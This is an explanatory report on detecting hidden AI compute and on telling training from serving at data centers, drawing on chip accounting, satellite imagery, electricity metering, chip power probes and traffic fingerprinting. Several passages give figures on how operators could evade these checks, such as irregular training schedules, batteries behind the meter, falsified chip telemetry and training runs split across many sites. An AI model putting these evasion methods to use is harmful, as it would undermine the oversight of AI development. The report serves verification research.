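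Generalist AI, an American robotics company, works on a larger scale. In November 2025 it reported having 270,000 hours of data on handling objects, and said it was adding 10,000 hours a week from homes, warehouses and other workplaces. If each person records 25 usable hours a week, adding that much takes about 400 people. A watcher might find advertisements for these jobs, or a bulk order for recording devices, but neither would show whether the company behind them was building a warehouse robot or a much more general system.

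Vehicle fleets are the easiest to see. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had about 2,500 driverless taxis in late 2025, and they had covered 127 million miles without a human driver by that September. California requires companies that test such cars on public roads to hold a permit and report their mileage each year. Tesla collects video from cars it has sold, so its fleet looks like ordinary traffic. Both companies use the data mostly to train cars to drive, so a large fleet is very weak evidence about frontier AI in general.

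### Automated laboratories

Some questions, including some in protein design, can be answered only by running an experiment. In automated laboratories, a model selects the experiments, robots mix the samples and measure the results, and the model uses those results to plan the next batch.

In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a project in which GPT-5 designed mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, and the cost of making the test protein fell by 40%. Because OpenAI used Ginkgo's laboratory, Ginkgo had a record of every mixture the model proposed. An outside laboratory therefore knows more about a developer's scientific aims than almost any other supplier does.

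A developer with its own laboratory keeps those records to itself, but outsiders hold other records of the laboratory. The developer buys liquid-handling robots and measuring instruments from a fairly small number of manufacturers, and it needs regular deliveries of chemicals. It may also need local permits, such as the one Cambridge, Massachusetts, requires for work with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources). Drug companies buy the same equipment and apply for the same permits, so an inspector who knows about the laboratory still has to find out whether an AI system is choosing the experiments.

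### Comparing the three kinds of interaction

| Interaction | What outsiders can see | Who holds the best evidence | How specific to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | The product, but not how the developer uses the data | The developer | Low, because most software companies collect usage data |
| Other companies' models | Nothing until somebody discloses it | The queried company | High, but it mainly identifies developers that are behind |
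| Physical world: robots and first-person video | Training centers and job advertisements; very little of the video work | Equipment suppliers, landlords and workers | Moderate, because most of it serves robotics |
| Physical world: vehicles | Cars on public roads, permits and some mileage reports | The fleet's owner and regulators | Low |
| Physical world: laboratories | Buildings, equipment orders and permits | Instrument makers and outside laboratories | Low without a list of the experiments |

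The activities that are easiest to see are mostly the least specific to advanced AI development. Distillation is the main exception, but nearly all the evidence for it is held by a private competitor, the company whose model is being distilled. To use all three kinds of evidence, a government would need AI companies' request logs as well as ordinary business and construction records.

### What simulation can replace in robotics

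A developer can avoid some physical data collection by training robots in simulation. A physics program calculates what happens when a motor turns or a hand closes, and thousands of simulated robots practice at once. The developer varies the friction, weights and lighting between attempts so that the model learns to handle a range of conditions that hopefully includes the real ones.

This has worked well for walking for several years because stiff legs on hard ground are fairly easy to simulate. Handling objects is more difficult, and cloth, cables and food are especially hard to model accurately.

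For some time the best results came from mixing simulated and real data. In March 2025 Nvidia took 11 hours to generate 780,000 simulated examples for its GR00T N1 robot model, equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstrations. Adding them to the real data improved the model's performance by 40%. Nvidia still started from human demonstrations, but it needed far fewer of them.

A year later the Allen Institute for AI trained a model called MolmoBot entirely in simulation, on about 1.8 million examples. In tests on real robots, which had to pick up and move objects, MolmoBot succeeded 79% of the time, against 39% for π0.5, a well-known model whose developer had collected a great deal of real robot data. The institute designed and ran the comparison itself, and moving solid objects around a table is one of the easier tasks to simulate. Even so, the result is strong evidence that a robot can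 learn to handle objects usefully without practicing in the real world.

For tasks like these, a developer could replace a hall full of robots and operators with more computing power. It would still want to check the results on real machines, but a few robots in an ordinary office would be enough.

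## Finding undeclared computers

A developer that replaces outside data with simulation or self-play needs more computing power, so hidden computers may be the main thing left for a monitor to find. The search can start from the chips, pictures of buildings or electricity records, and each approach stops working at a different facility size.

### Counting the chips

Chip accounting compares what manufacturers sold with what known owners have. Epoch AI estimates both from earnings reports, analysts' figures and news coverage, according to its *FAQ*. Koopmanschap and Barten use its numbers for sales through 2025, which total about 20.2 million H100-equivalents of frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to particular companies and assigned 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to other owners. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes a correction of about 1 million H100-equivalents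 as roughly 5% of the total, which also implies a total of about 20 million.

Most of the 3.4 million probably belong to organizations that aren't hiding anything, such as smaller cloud providers, national computing projects and research laboratories. CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud providers, has 850 megawatts of active data center capacity. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the building's other power use, so CoreWeave alone could account for about 600,000 H100-equivalents.

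Koopmanschap and Barten guess that more thorough tracing would leave about a million chips with no known owner. That is an approximate upper bound on the size of any hidden cluster. It isn't very reassuring, because a million H100s would finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month if each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

The bound also applies only to chips without a known owner. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and one of them could in principle put some of its chips in a building that nobody knows about. To rule this out, someone has to locate the chips as well as their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had found facilities housing only 15% of the 20.2 million. Coverage had reached 44%, across 86 sites, by September 2026 (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*), and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives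 46% for December 3, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. More than half of the world's AI computing power is therefore probably missing from this public database. Most of the missing power isn't secret, since Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later.

Timing causes further gaps. Epoch AI generally counts a chip when the manufacturer delivers it, perhaps to a company that assembles servers, and the chip may take months to reach a working data center. Until then, it looks much like a diverted chip. The volumes are also growing. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026. A 1% error in that estimate would be 20,000 H100-equivalents.

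### Following purchases and payments

Chip smuggling into China tests how well purchase records reveal hidden computers, because US export controls give buyers a reason to hide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) finds evidence in indictments and investigative reporting for nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It estimates the true total at 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Across that range, investigators had documented between less than a fifth and nearly all of the smuggled total.

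Customs records can show that equipment is missing without showing who has it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Private documents are more informative. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* reports that the Financial Times used sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge to trace $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips over three months.

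Banks look for money laundering by connecting transactions that seem innocent separately. A short forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, proposes doing the same for AI by linking company registries, public tenders, shipping records, building permits, requests for grid connections and job advertisements. The author calls the idea very raw, but it addresses a real weakness in that different people hold these records.

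Such a system would work best on large projects. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the cost of Huawei's AI data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about $79,000 each. At that price, 10,000 would cost $790 million, which is hard to spend without a bank or supplier noticing. A hundred would cost about $8 million, an ordinary equipment purchase for a hospital or a film studio. A government that buys from its own chipmaker with a secret budget may leave no commercial record, however large the purchase.

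### Cooling equipment from above

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat, so satellite analysts look mainly for cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that this sign gets weaker as facilities get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, usually through rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building looks odd.

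An operator with 1,000 H100-equivalents can cool them with air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A facility with 100 fits entirely in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units, the kind 43% of US commercial buildings have.

The main test of this reasoning is a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers. It found every sampled facility above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are very little evidence, since a classifier that found half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

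The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, is more pessimistic about searching. The analyst doubts that satellite images can reliably find even very large data centers from scratch, because many look like any other big building and some Amazon designs show no clear cooling equipment. The analyst found that the images work well, however, for following construction at a known address. In April 2025, Khazna, the company building a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only around August.

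These two assessments are compatible, because recognizing a data center in a picture is much easier than searching a country for one. The Federation of American Scientists puts the lowest commercial price for images at about $15 per square kilometer, so photographing all of China once would cost over $140 million. Someone would then still have to rule out every warehouse and factory. Thermal satellites may help. HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 meters apart.

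Once analysts know where a site is, they can also roughly estimate its size from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Horinger has 170 megawatts of power for its computers. It used satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, Huawei's disclosures and information about the available chips. According to TechSpot, estimates from the cooling model can vary by a factor of two depending on how fast the fans run, which satellite images can't show.

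Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, roughly twice what Koopmanschap and Barten assume. If satellites can spot a site that draws 10 megawatts, they could spot one with Huawei chips equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. Undeclared computers are therefore easier to find in a country that depends on less efficient chips.

### A small cluster on its own meter

Electricity records might reveal much smaller clusters than satellites can. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) starts with 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that the 2025 draft treaty would leave unregistered. An H100 server, including its processors, memory and fans, uses about 1 kilowatt per chip in practice. Cooling adds roughly 60%, which brings 16 chips to about 26 kilowatts, compared with 1.2 kilowatts for an average American household. Newer chips reduce the load only moderately,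 since a single Nvidia B200 server matches the performance of about 18 H100s and draws about 18 kilowatts with cooling.

Parshall uses two figures that most business meters can already provide. Average load is the energy a customer uses divided by the number of hours. Load factor is the average load divided by the peak load. A shop that uses 50 kilowatts for half the day and 10 for the other half has an average load of 30 kilowatts and a load factor of 0.6. A cluster that trains day and night has a load factor close to 1.

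Average load alone leaves too many candidates, because about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts. Load factor eliminates nearly all of them. Among 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. In a national computer model of such buildings, about eight out of 492,000 did. The metered share is several hundred times the modeled one, and the metered buildings aren't a representative sample, but even the metered share would mean visiting only about 3,700 buildings nationwide. Neither share covers buildings that average between 25 and 50 kilowatts, the range that would include a 16-chip cluster on its own meter.

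Utilities already search for hidden loads this way. Court filings show that Sacramento's utility gave police the addresses of customers whose power use averaged more than about 3.8 kilowatts, because they might be growing cannabis. A 16-chip cluster uses about seven times as much. In Dagestan, in southern Russia, engineers looking for cryptocurrency miners cut off the internet in two villages without warning. The load on the grid fell by 3.2 megawatts, about as much as 900 mining machines use.

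### Energy balance and the British Columbia precedent

A customer who bypasses the meter does not appear in these records, but the utility can still detect the missing power through an energy balance. It measures the power entering a branch of the grid and subtracts what the customers' meters record and what the wires and transformers normally lose. If 1,000 kilowatts enter, the meters record 930 and normal losses are 40, then 30 kilowatts are unaccounted for.

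Parshall tried this with readings from the California Institute of Technology's campus. The unexplained remainder typically fluctuated by about 4 to 5 kilowatts, so switching on a 26-kilowatt cluster would cause a jump five to seven times as large. However, about once a day the remainder jumped by 19 to 24 kilowatts for ordinary reasons, which leaves little margin for telling the two apart. A cluster that was already running when monitoring began would also be hard to distinguish from normal losses.

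The best precedent is from British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 sites were each using 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as a 16-chip cluster. The utility, BC Hydro, compared customers' meter readings with those from about 9,000 other points on the grid and sent crews to investigate discrepancies. It reports reducing theft by more than 80%.

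Three things weaken this precedent. BC Hydro credits the reduction to its whole smart-meter program, and theft had been declining since 2012, several years before the utility added energy balancing across feeders (the lines that leave a local substation). The sites may also have been two or three times as large as a 16-chip cluster, because the estimate of 4,000 covers mainly the lamps and leaves out most of the fans and cooling. Most importantly, the growers were stealing electricity. If a developer pays for its electricity, there is no gap between supply and metered use for an energy balance to detect.

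### Training spread over many sites

Sixteen chips alone can't train a frontier model, so clusters this small matter only if many of them can work together. In ordinary training, every chip works on the same version of the model and exchanges updates with the others after each batch of data. Developers therefore put the chips close together, with very fast connections. A newer method called DiLoCo gives each site its own complete copy of the model. Each site trains its copy on many batches, and then the sites combine their changes and continue from the combined version. The sites exchange updates much less often, so slower connections are enough.

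Parshall used Robi Rahman's simulator to estimate how splitting a training run affects the number of clusters it needs. A run of 10^26 FLOP over two years would take 131 clusters of 16 chips, compared with 124 if splitting added no work. Limited memory can be a much bigger obstacle. Each site has to hold the whole model, so sites with little memory can train only a small model, which needs much more training to perform equally well. If each cluster had only the 1,280 gigabytes that the draft treaty allows without registration, the same run would take 298 clusters. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 33,838 instead of 1,313. The additional training would also use more data, so a memory limit might lead a secret project's developers back to the data gathering they hoped to avoid.

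A paying developer could instead put each cluster behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice a cluster that used less than 20% of its host's electricity. On that assumption, about 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide 16 chips. Inspectors could not tell from electricity records alone which sites were hiding them, so they would have to visit.

They wouldn't have to visit all of them, because a large run needs many clusters and finding one exposes the run. Suppose that N sites could be hosts, S of them have a cluster, and inspectors visit k at random. Each cluster escapes with probability 1 − k/N, so the chance that all of them escape is about (1 − k/N)^S. Setting this to 5% gives

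k = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/S))

With 235,000 possible hosts and 131 clusters, k is about 5,300 visits over two years, or 2,650 a year. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

| Size of run | 16-chip clusters | 128-chip clusters | 2,048-chip clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 clusters, 24,112 visits a year | 2 clusters, 8,239 visits | 1 cluster, 329 visits |
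| 10^26 FLOP | 131 clusters, 2,649 visits | 18 clusters, 1,627 visits | 1 cluster, 329 visits |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 clusters, 267 visits | 174 clusters, 181 visits | 12 clusters, 77 visits |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they require more clusters. Larger clusters are also easier to find because few businesses use enough power to hide one. If inspectors didn't know the size of the clusters, they would have to search for every size at once. This would take about 6,700 visits a year for a run of 10^26 FLOP and about 40,000 for one of 10^25.

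These figures assume that a visit to the right site always finds the cluster. If only half of such visits succeed, most of them double. The figures also assume that electricity records expose every cluster that uses more than 20% of its host's power. Parshall tested a very simple screen that flags any meter whose monthly use rises by 20% and stays there for six months. It missed 17% to 26% of these clusters. Together, the two problems would roughly quadruple the inspections for a run spread over many sites. For a 10^26 run on 16-chip clusters, that is about 10,600 a year, still well below OSHA's total.

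The estimates apply to a government searching its own country with meters it trusts, and Parshall leaves out clusters that generate their own power. A government hiding its own project could falsify or withhold the electricity records, which would leave foreign inspectors with much less evidence. The number of people involved would still be a problem for the project. Each host may know about the cluster, and repairs alone would require one or two full-time technicians for 131 clusters.

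### Checking the 20,000-chip estimate

Parshall also considers a run of 10^27 FLOP in a single place and estimates that it would take about 20,000 H100s, drawing 32 megawatts for two years. The calculation divides the size of the run by what one chip can do in that time:

10^27 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 6.4 × 10^7) ≈ 19,800

The numbers in brackets are the chip's peak rate in operations per second, the share of that rate it achieves in practice, and the number of seconds in 740 days.

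The arithmetic is correct, but the peak rate is for 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and faster to process than the 16-bit numbers that developers have more often used for training. At the 16-bit rate, which Parshall uses elsewhere to define the 16-chip cluster, the run needs about 40,000 chips and 63 megawatts. The estimate of 20,000 chips comes from a footnote, and Parshall says that AI wrote most of the footnotes. The estimate is possible because developers can do much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, but it is near the low end. It also assumes that the chips never stop, and if they were idle 10% of the time, the run would need 22,000.

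The two-year period matters even more. A very long run isn't worth starting, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. Parshall's limit of 740 days assumes a treaty has slowed progress so that algorithms improve by only 50% a year. At today's pace, the limit would be about four and a half months, and finishing 10^27 FLOP in that time would take more than 100,000 chips even at the 8-bit rate.

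Between 20,000 and 40,000 chips therefore seems reasonable under a treaty, and more without one. A site of either size would use well over 10 megawatts, the level at which satellites seem able to detect one. About fifty American industrial sites use enough power to hide even the smaller site, and they are mostly well-documented facilities such as refineries and steel mills. The inspection figures also use the 8-bit rate. At the 16-bit rate, a run would need about twice as many clusters, and inspectors would need only about half as many visits.

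### How the methods compare by size

Koopmanschap and Barten compare methods for detecting computers of four sizes. The table below adds the cost of each size at Horinger's price per H100-equivalent. Koopmanschap and Barten's power figures assume about 1 kilowatt per chip, which is less than Parshall's figure of 1.6 kilowatts including cooling.

| H100-equivalents | Power | From a satellite | In electricity records | Cost |
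|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Difficult to hide | Visible, though some cryptocurrency mines use more | $7.9 billion |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a small building | Visible, but 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide use more | $790 million |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Similar to hospitals and cold-storage warehouses | $79 million |
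| 100 | 0.1 MW | A container with ordinary air conditioning | Similar to many medium-sized businesses | $7.9 million |

They conclude that outsiders can find most facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them. They think outsiders can't rule out a deliberately hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Koopmanschap and Barten see no distinctive electrical sign at 100 H100-equivalents, whereas Parshall thinks a utility could find 16 chips. They differ partly because Koopmanschap and Barten rely mostly on the size of the load. They note that a data center's load is unusually flat, but they assume that a great many medium-sized businesses have flat loads too. Parshall's building data suggest that very few do, which is a good reason to prefer the 16-chip estimate for a cluster on its own meter. But Parshall assumes access to meter readings, and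 Koopmanschap and Barten also consider states that won't share them. Electricity monitoring can miss a cluster of any size if the utility doesn't cooperate.

### Smaller and more scattered targets

All of these methods become less useful as algorithms become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. They also cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. Together, these trends would cut the electricity needed to train a given model by a factor of almost five each year. In less than four years, a training run that needs a 10-megawatt site today would need only 26 kilowatts. With the slower progress that Parshall expects under a treaty, the same decline would take nearly 13 years. Restricting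 research into better algorithms would therefore keep these methods useful for longer.

Better algorithms also help developers with large data centers, who will probably stay ahead of anyone with a small one. A government worried about a rival taking the lead can therefore keep concentrating on large sites, but one worried about a particular dangerous ability has to look for progressively smaller sites each year.

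Distributed training also lets a developer avoid having one large site. Scher and Thiergart describe a training run on 100,000 H100s, split evenly among 20 data centers. Each data center would draw about 6 megawatts, which is probably too little to detect by satellite, and they think a state could hide a cluster of that size. They expect a state to accept an extra cost of 30% for this. A developer could also split its purchases among many buyers, much as people divide cash deposits to avoid a bank's reporting threshold.

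Splitting also adds risks of detection. If a watcher has a 10% chance of finding each of the 20 sites, and the chances are independent, the probability of finding at least one is 88%. The sites also have to send each other updates over outside networks, whereas a single data center would keep that traffic inside the building.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that watchers should track chips rather than search for data centers. Splitting a training run doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, and only a few factories can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that tracking new chips would remain feasible as hidden sites get smaller. But tracking from the factory covers only new chips, and manufacturers had already sold some 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

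## Telling what a known data center is doing

Once a data center has been found or declared by its owner, a watcher still has to work out what its chips are doing. They may be training a model, running a finished model to answer requests (serving), or doing something unrelated to AI, such as weather forecasting. The building and its cooling equipment look much the same in each case. A watcher who knows the chips are serving a model may still not know what the model is used for, because AI agents doing secret research use chips in much the same way as a chatbot with paying customers.

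Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. The layers are largely independent, so one may catch what another misses. The three technical layers are security features built into the chips, taps on the network cables, and sensors outside the chips, such as power meters. The other three rely on people and include whistleblower programs and interviews with staff. Several tests of sensors and chip readings published in 2026 provide some evidence about how well the technical layers would work.

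### Why training makes power pulse

In ordinary large-scale training, the chips exchange updates after every batch of data, so they all work in the same cycle, which takes about a second. They draw close to full power while they calculate. While they exchange updates, their arithmetic units are mostly idle, and power drops by around 30%. If the chips in a building draw 100 megawatts, its load might swing by about 30 megawatts each cycle. Grid operators already treat such swings as an engineering problem.

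Serving also makes each chip's power use rise and fall. In measurements in *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), power peaks briefly when a model processes a prompt, then drops while it generates the answer. But different groups of chips serve different customers at different moments, so the swings mostly cancel out across a building. If 10,000 independent groups each fluctuate by 1 kilowatt, their total fluctuates by only about 100 kilowatts (1 kilowatt times the square root of 10,000), compared with 10,000 kilowatts if they all moved in step.

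*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses this difference to look for training with a single meter on a building's power supply. The rhythm of training drifts, because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, and an overheating chip or a congested cable can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. Looking for a strong signal at one fixed frequency is therefore not enough, so the paper uses Viterbi tracking, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, to follow the frequency as it changes.

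The software cuts five minutes of meter readings into 36 overlapping segments of 16 seconds. For each segment, it measures how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between about 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then picks one frequency per segment so that the resulting path has the highest possible score:

V = (sum of L − sum of J) / 36

L is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the variation's strength at the chosen frequency to its strength at the typical frequency in that segment. J is the number of steps the path moves up or down the list of frequencies from one segment to the next. Each step subtracts one point, and a frequency with 2.7 times the typical variation adds one point.

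A training rhythm gets a high score even when it drifts, because the path can follow it with little penalty. During serving, the strongest frequency jumps around at random, so the path either takes many penalized steps or stays on weak frequencies, either of which lowers the score. One simulated serving example scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

### Detection rates, disguises and false alarms

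Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of five-minute windows would trigger a false alarm when the main workload was serving. The tracker detected at least 96% of training runs that operators did not try to hide, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. A test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. A meter that filtered out fast variations first would need to take about 3.4 readings a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. The ordinary business meters that could help find a small hidden cluster are far too slow for this, so inspectors would need permission to install their own.

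An operator who knows about the tracker can try to disguise the rhythm. Of the eight methods that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, only a very irregular training schedule avoided detection in a large share of windows. The strongest version did so in 73% of five-minute windows without slowing the chips, but in a test on a small language model, it took 93% more computing to reach the same quality. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need nearly 2 × 10^26, though the penalty might be different for a frontier model.

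A real training run lasts for weeks, which gives inspectors many more chances to detect it. There are 288 five-minute windows in a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate produces about three alarms a day at an innocent site, and a single alarm is weak evidence. The researchers combine the windows by calculating p for each one, which is roughly the share of innocent windows that score at least as high, and multiplying together the values of 1/(2√p). A window with p = 0.5 multiplies the running total by about 0.7, and a window with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5.

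The inspectors raise an alarm when the total passes 1,000. If innocent windows are independent, this should happen at no more than one innocent site in a thousand, however long the inspectors watch. Within a day, this test detected 87% of the runs with the strongest disguise. Most of the other 13% would have gone undetected however long the inspectors watched.

Other loads can have a similar rhythm. The study includes five simulated loads that don't train a model, such as a non-AI program with a similar cycle and customer requests that arrive in regular bursts. Some classifiers used more information than the tracker but still labeled each of these loads as training at least 97% of the time. A finished model processing many documents in batches might also be mistaken for training.

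The biggest weakness is that all the power data were simulated, because measurements of whole facilities are proprietary. The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements, but the researchers designed the serving part themselves and have not checked it against real sites. Batteries between the meter and the chips could flatten the load, and a data center might install them anyway to protect the grid. Inspectors would then need a meter on the chips' side of the batteries.

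The tracker is also designed to find one dominant training run, but AI development involves much other work. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the computing behind Olmo 3, a family of open models. Experiments, failed runs and other development work took 82% of the chip-hours, and the final training runs took the rest. A site full of small experiments would have many weak rhythms, which the simulation treats as innocent background.

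### Adding up the energy

Total energy use might seem a good way to measure how much computing a site has done:

energy = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead

The energy a chip uses per operation depends on how precisely it represents numbers, what the numbers are, and how fast it runs. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the same kind of 16-bit arithmetic used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation on Nvidia A100 chips. An operator who does the declared work at the low end of this range can use the energy saved for hidden work, and total energy use will still look normal.

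In the worst case, inspectors using an energy meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's full capacity at the declared precision. Real schedules may never reach this upper limit, but researchers hid 41% in a practical test. The limit falls to 34% if inspectors can rerun the declared work on their own hardware and know the chip's clock speed, which nobody can yet check reliably from outside. It falls to about 6% with further assumptions about what the hidden work is. The meter therefore seems more useful for identifying the kind of work than for measuring its amount.

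### Measurements nearer the chip

Sensors on individual chips get a clearer signal than a meter for the whole building. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. Training stands out mainly because power drops briefly when the chip updates the model's weights, a step limited by how fast the chip can move data.

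They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. The classifier caught each of three disguises at least 99% of the time, even though it had not seen that disguise before. It caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for the drop in power at each update raised this to at least 98%.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training without extra hardware. It uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including temperature, power and memory use, sampled once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, it was 98.2% accurate at telling whether a chip was training. It wrongly flagged about 3% of other work, so at a site with 10,000 chips and no training, it might flag 300 of them at any moment.

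The more serious problem is that the operator controls the software that reads these values and could make it report false ones. Chips would need a tamper-resistant way to report the true values, which does not exist yet.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of training or disguises. Inspectors record what a chip's declared work looks like, then flag anything that looks different. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of serving on one chip, typically after three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be a scientific calculation.

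The monitor's weak point is its initial recordings. With recordings from only a single day, it wrongly flagged 29% of ordinary serving on other days. Those errors are obvious, but if the operator manages to run some training while the inspectors are recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without raising any false alarms, so it appears to work perfectly. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and occasionally test the monitor with training that resembles the kind they are worried about.

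| Study | Where the readings come from | Tested on | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | A meter on the building's supply | Simulated sites | At least 96% detected | 27% of five-minute windows, 87% of runs over a day |
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own counters | Nine chip models, up to eight chips at once | 98.2% accuracy over all workloads | 43% |
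| Gargiulo and Kulp | A probe on the chip's power cables | One chip, 17 models | 97% accuracy over all workloads | 48% to 88%, or at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Kimpson | The same kind of probe | One chip, one small model | All windows flagged | At least 99.9%, but without the hardest disguise from the two other chip studies |

The studies used different disguises, so the last column doesn't show which method is best. The chip-level evidence has the advantage of coming from real hardware, but nobody has shown that inspectors could run such probes on thousands of chips at once. If they probed only a sample, they would learn little about the other chips unless the operator couldn't predict which ones they would choose.

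### Does reinforcement learning have the same pulse?

Reinforcement learning (RL) alternates between generating attempts at tasks and updating the model. The detection studies focus on more conventional training, so one has to infer how well their methods would work on RL from measurements of RL itself.

Generating attempts is technically the same as serving, and it is most of the work. Morrison and colleagues found that it used 87% of the energy in the post-training specific to Olmo 3's larger reasoning model. The chips generating attempts drew about 600 watts each, while those updating the model averaged 130 to 220 watts because they spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for attempts.

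*Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) describes three ways to organize reinforcement learning. The same chips can alternate between generating attempts and updating the model. Two groups of chips can each do one of these jobs, waiting for the other group to finish. Or both groups can work at the same time, with one generating new attempts while the other updates the model using earlier ones.

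If the same chips alternate between tasks, the whole site's power alternates between two patterns, but much more slowly than once a second. Attempts by the Olmo 3 reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and if a model writes one token every 30 milliseconds, 10,000 tokens take five minutes. The tracker would miss this cycle because it searches for cycles of about half a second to three seconds.

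The usual pulse should return while the chips update the model, but only briefly. In Olmo 3, generation took about eight times as long as an update. At that ratio, the pulse would be present about a ninth of the time. Inspectors could also look for the slow cycle between generation and updates, which would be easier to measure, but they would have to learn what else at a data center repeats every few minutes.

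When separate groups of chips do the generating and updating, the generating chips always look like they are serving, and only the updating chips produce the pulse. In the RL stage for Olmo 3's larger non-reasoning model, the updating chips used about 18% of the energy. The tracker did find training that made up only 20% of a site's AI load, but the rest of the load in that simulation was small training runs. Serving is noisier than those runs, so the pulse might be harder to find amid serving. Probes on individual chips should work better, provided that some of them are on the updating chips.

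Power patterns may also change for innocent reasons. Sharma and colleagues at Nvidia cut energy use by up to 28% by running chips at lower clock speeds during parts of RL. A detector trained on older recordings might then make more mistakes.

A steady training pulse is therefore fairly good evidence of conventional training, but its absence is only weak evidence that a site isn't improving a model. RL used about 17% of the computing for Olmo 3. The larger that share is at a frontier developer, the weaker the evidence from a missing pulse.

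### Fingerprinting the traffic

A different approach is to check the data that enters and leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of all this data. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.

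The process would work like this:

1. Inspectors make sure that every connection between the cluster and the outside world passes through a gateway device.
2. The gateway overwrites parts of the network packets in which the operator could hide messages. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a code.
3. It calculates a hash for each batch of packets and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator gets a copy of everything sent to them and can confirm that no secrets are leaking.
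4. The operator stores the original data.
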